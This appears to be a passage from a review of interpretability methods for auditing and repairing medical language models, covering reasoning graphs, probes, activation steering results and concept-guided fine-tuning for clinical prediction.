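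Behavioural tests measure what a patient would be told, but only for the cases in the test. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), which compares models' triage advice with physicians', found that clinically irrelevant changes in a patient's wording could alter the advice. It warns that even a strong score wouldn't show that a model is ready for clinical use. An internal audit is even less direct evidence of how a model would affect patients, since a distorted belief inside the model may never change the treatment.

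### What the written reasoning adds

A model's written reasoning can reveal an error that the final answer hides, and reading it doesn't require access to activations. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), which tested decisions about cancer care, models named the correct next step in their reasoning but didn't choose it in 3.1% to 9.1% of items. An automatic scorer checked only whether the text mentioned the step, so the models may have known the right step and failed to use that knowledge, or they may have mentioned the step in order to reject it.

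Reasoning can also lead a model away from the right answer. *MedProb* (2026), which tests models on medical images, gives examples where a probe recovered the correct answer but the model's written answer was wrong. In one, the model accurately described the shape and colour of what it saw, then wrongly argued that they indicated a cartilage tumour. These examples were selected from the probe's successes, so they don't show how often it would beat the written answer.

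Patel (2026), in *Clinical Reasoning Graphs*, tried to make models' written diagnostic reasoning easier to compare. Five models had written 750 pieces of reasoning about 50 difficult published cases. GPT-5.4 converted each piece into a graph that links findings to the diagnoses they support or oppose. Patel then compared the graphs from pairs of models on the same case. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity was 0.488 when both models were right and 0.484 when both were wrong.

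The score hardly measures clinical content, so this result is weak evidence that correct and incorrect diagnoses come from much the same reasoning. Shared findings and diagnoses contributed only about 0.3% of the score, and most of the rest came from the shape of the graphs. Graphs with randomly shuffled labels still scored 0.466, compared with 0.825 for two graphs of the same text. If one model argued for pneumonia and another for heart failure in a similar format, their graphs could look alike.

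A single graph may be more useful to an auditor than the similarity score. In one of Patel's examples, a model first gave a scarring lung disease a probability of 60%, then listed three findings against it and switched to sarcoidosis, at 65%. An auditor looking for anchoring could count how often a model lists a finding against its leading diagnosis and leaves the probability unchanged. Patel, a physician, checked 30 graphs against the texts and judged 98.4% of the links correct. But the graphs record only what a model writes, and the steering experiments on early commitment showed that a model can write a justification for an answer that steering caused it to give.

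### Matching the repair to the fault

The strongest argument for an internal audit is that models giving the same wrong answer can need different fixes. Suppose a model reads a positive test result and must say whether the patient is more likely than not to have the disease. The correct probability is 16% in the clinic where 2% of patients have the disease and 69% in the clinic where 20% do.

| Decoded belief | Answer | Example | What to repair |
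|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 2% clinic: belief 16%, answer "yes" | How the model turns its belief into an answer, for example with a new threshold or prompt |
| Wrong | Right | 20% clinic: belief 90%, answer "yes" | How it weighs the base rate, although this answer needs no correction |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2% clinic: belief 90%, answer "yes" | How it weighs the base rate, or its knowledge of the test |
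| Right | Right | 2% clinic: belief 16%, answer "no" | Nothing, but check that other repairs don't spoil it |

A behavioural test that covers both clinics can expose the wrong belief in the second row, because that belief leads to a wrong answer in the 2% clinic. Telling the first row from the third is harder, because the model gives the same wrong answer in both.

A tester can sometimes detect a belief that a model holds but doesn't use, without examining the model's activations. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang et al., 2026) describes models that could correctly state that a biased coin lands heads 70% of the time, but didn't produce heads at that rate when asked to simulate tosses. A tester could similarly ask a medical model for a probability in one conversation and a decision in another.

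An internal audit can also confuse the two rows. If the probe, not the model, computed the 16%, a model that belongs in the third row will appear in the first, and changing the threshold won't make the model use the base rate.

### Why steering repairs so little

For a model with the right belief and the wrong answer, steering seems an obvious repair. Basu and colleagues tried four methods, one on Steerling-8B, a model built around labelled medical concepts, and three on Qwen. These are their main results, including the best for each method:

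| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Setting hazard concepts to a high value seen in detected hazards (Steerling) | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 |
| Switching off hazard concepts (Steerling) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Switching off random concepts (Steerling) | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Setting 20 sparse-autoencoder features to their typical value in detected hazards (Qwen) | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
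| "Activation patching" at layer 22 (Qwen) | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Steering at layer 23 (Qwen) | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The Steerling results look like noise. The model originally flagged 36% of these hazards. Flagging a fresh 36% at random would have "corrected" 36% of its misses and "lost" 64% of its detections. Switching off random concepts corrected 31% and lost 62%.

Changing 20 of the sparse autoencoder's features had no effect, which Basu and colleagues attribute to later layers compensating for the change. A poor autoencoder is another possible reason. They trained it on about 63,000 tokens, and around 1,455 features were active on each token, so changing 20 may have done very little. In *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, Mu and Chen (2026) trained theirs on about 410 million tokens and allowed 64 active features per token.

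The last two methods are nearly the same. Both push the activations along the average difference between detected and missed hazards, rather than copying activations from another run as patching normally does. They corrected 11 and 15 more hazards than they lost, respectively. At a lower strength, a push in a random direction lost more hazards than it corrected, so the direction probably mattered.

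Even these gains are hard to interpret. The researchers calculated the directions from the same hazards they tried to correct. The refined search suggests that about 40 of the 79 "missed" hazards weren't missed, so some corrections may be only changes in phrasing. The comparison also leaves out the 256 harmless cases. A push that makes the model recommend urgent care more readily would correct many misses and lose few detections, but it could also send healthy people to hospital.

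Liu's results on medical exam questions are more discouraging. Liu studied questions that Llama 3.1 8B got right in at least six of ten attempts, but not all, so the model evidently had the knowledge it needed. A probe could identify the failures somewhat better than chance, but steering against them in 29 ways produced no reliable gain. Steering often changed answers, but it spoiled about as many as it corrected, or more. Removing the direction associated with the failures lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing random directions made almost no difference. Liu's explanation is that the direction overlaps heavily with the computation the model needs for correct answers.

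Other repairs worked better. Taking a majority vote over ten answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points but took ten times as much computation. A small network trained to adjust the activations more flexibly raised accuracy by 2.8 points, correcting 140 wrong answers but making 104 correct ones wrong.

Probes may be more useful for deciding when to distrust a model than for correcting it. Liu trained one to predict whether an answer was right. On new questions its AUC was 0.610, compared with 0.569 for the best measure based on the output of a single run. When the model answered only the 60% of questions with the highest probe scores, its accuracy rose by 5.5 points, to 72.3%. Asking the model how confident it was gave an AUC of 0.635, but the changed prompt lowered its accuracy by 5.7 points, whereas the probe doesn't change the answers.

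### Does concept-guided fine-tuning do better?

Researchers can also use interpretability during training, so that the model can adapt to having features removed. Mu and Chen did this with small models that read intensive-care patients' discharge notes and predicted who would die within 30 days of leaving hospital, which is clinical prediction rather than diagnosis. They trained a sparse autoencoder and had a language model label its features. They then subtracted the features that reflected formatting or the removal of patients' names while training the later layers on the task.

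The method significantly improved the AUC over ordinary fine-tuning in four of eight comparisons, including one rise from 0.832 to 0.858. On a measure that gives more weight to finding the rare deaths, it scored higher in six comparisons and lower in two, but none of the gains was significant. Performance fell when the researchers instead blocked the same number of features related to mortality, so the choice of features mattered.

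Mu and Chen did not compare their method with steering a finished model, so the study can't show which is better. It gives some support to Basu and colleagues' suggestion that changing a model's weights may succeed where steering fails. In diagnosis, though, the method could cause the base-rate neglect it is meant to remove. A note's template may reveal that the note comes from a specialist clinic, where a disease is ten times as common as in a family practice. If researchers suppress the template as a formatting artefact, and nothing else in the note identifies the clinic, the model can't take the higher base rate into account. Mu and Chen acknowledge that such features may carry valid clinical information, and recommend that experts review the list of features before anyone uses the method in a clinic.
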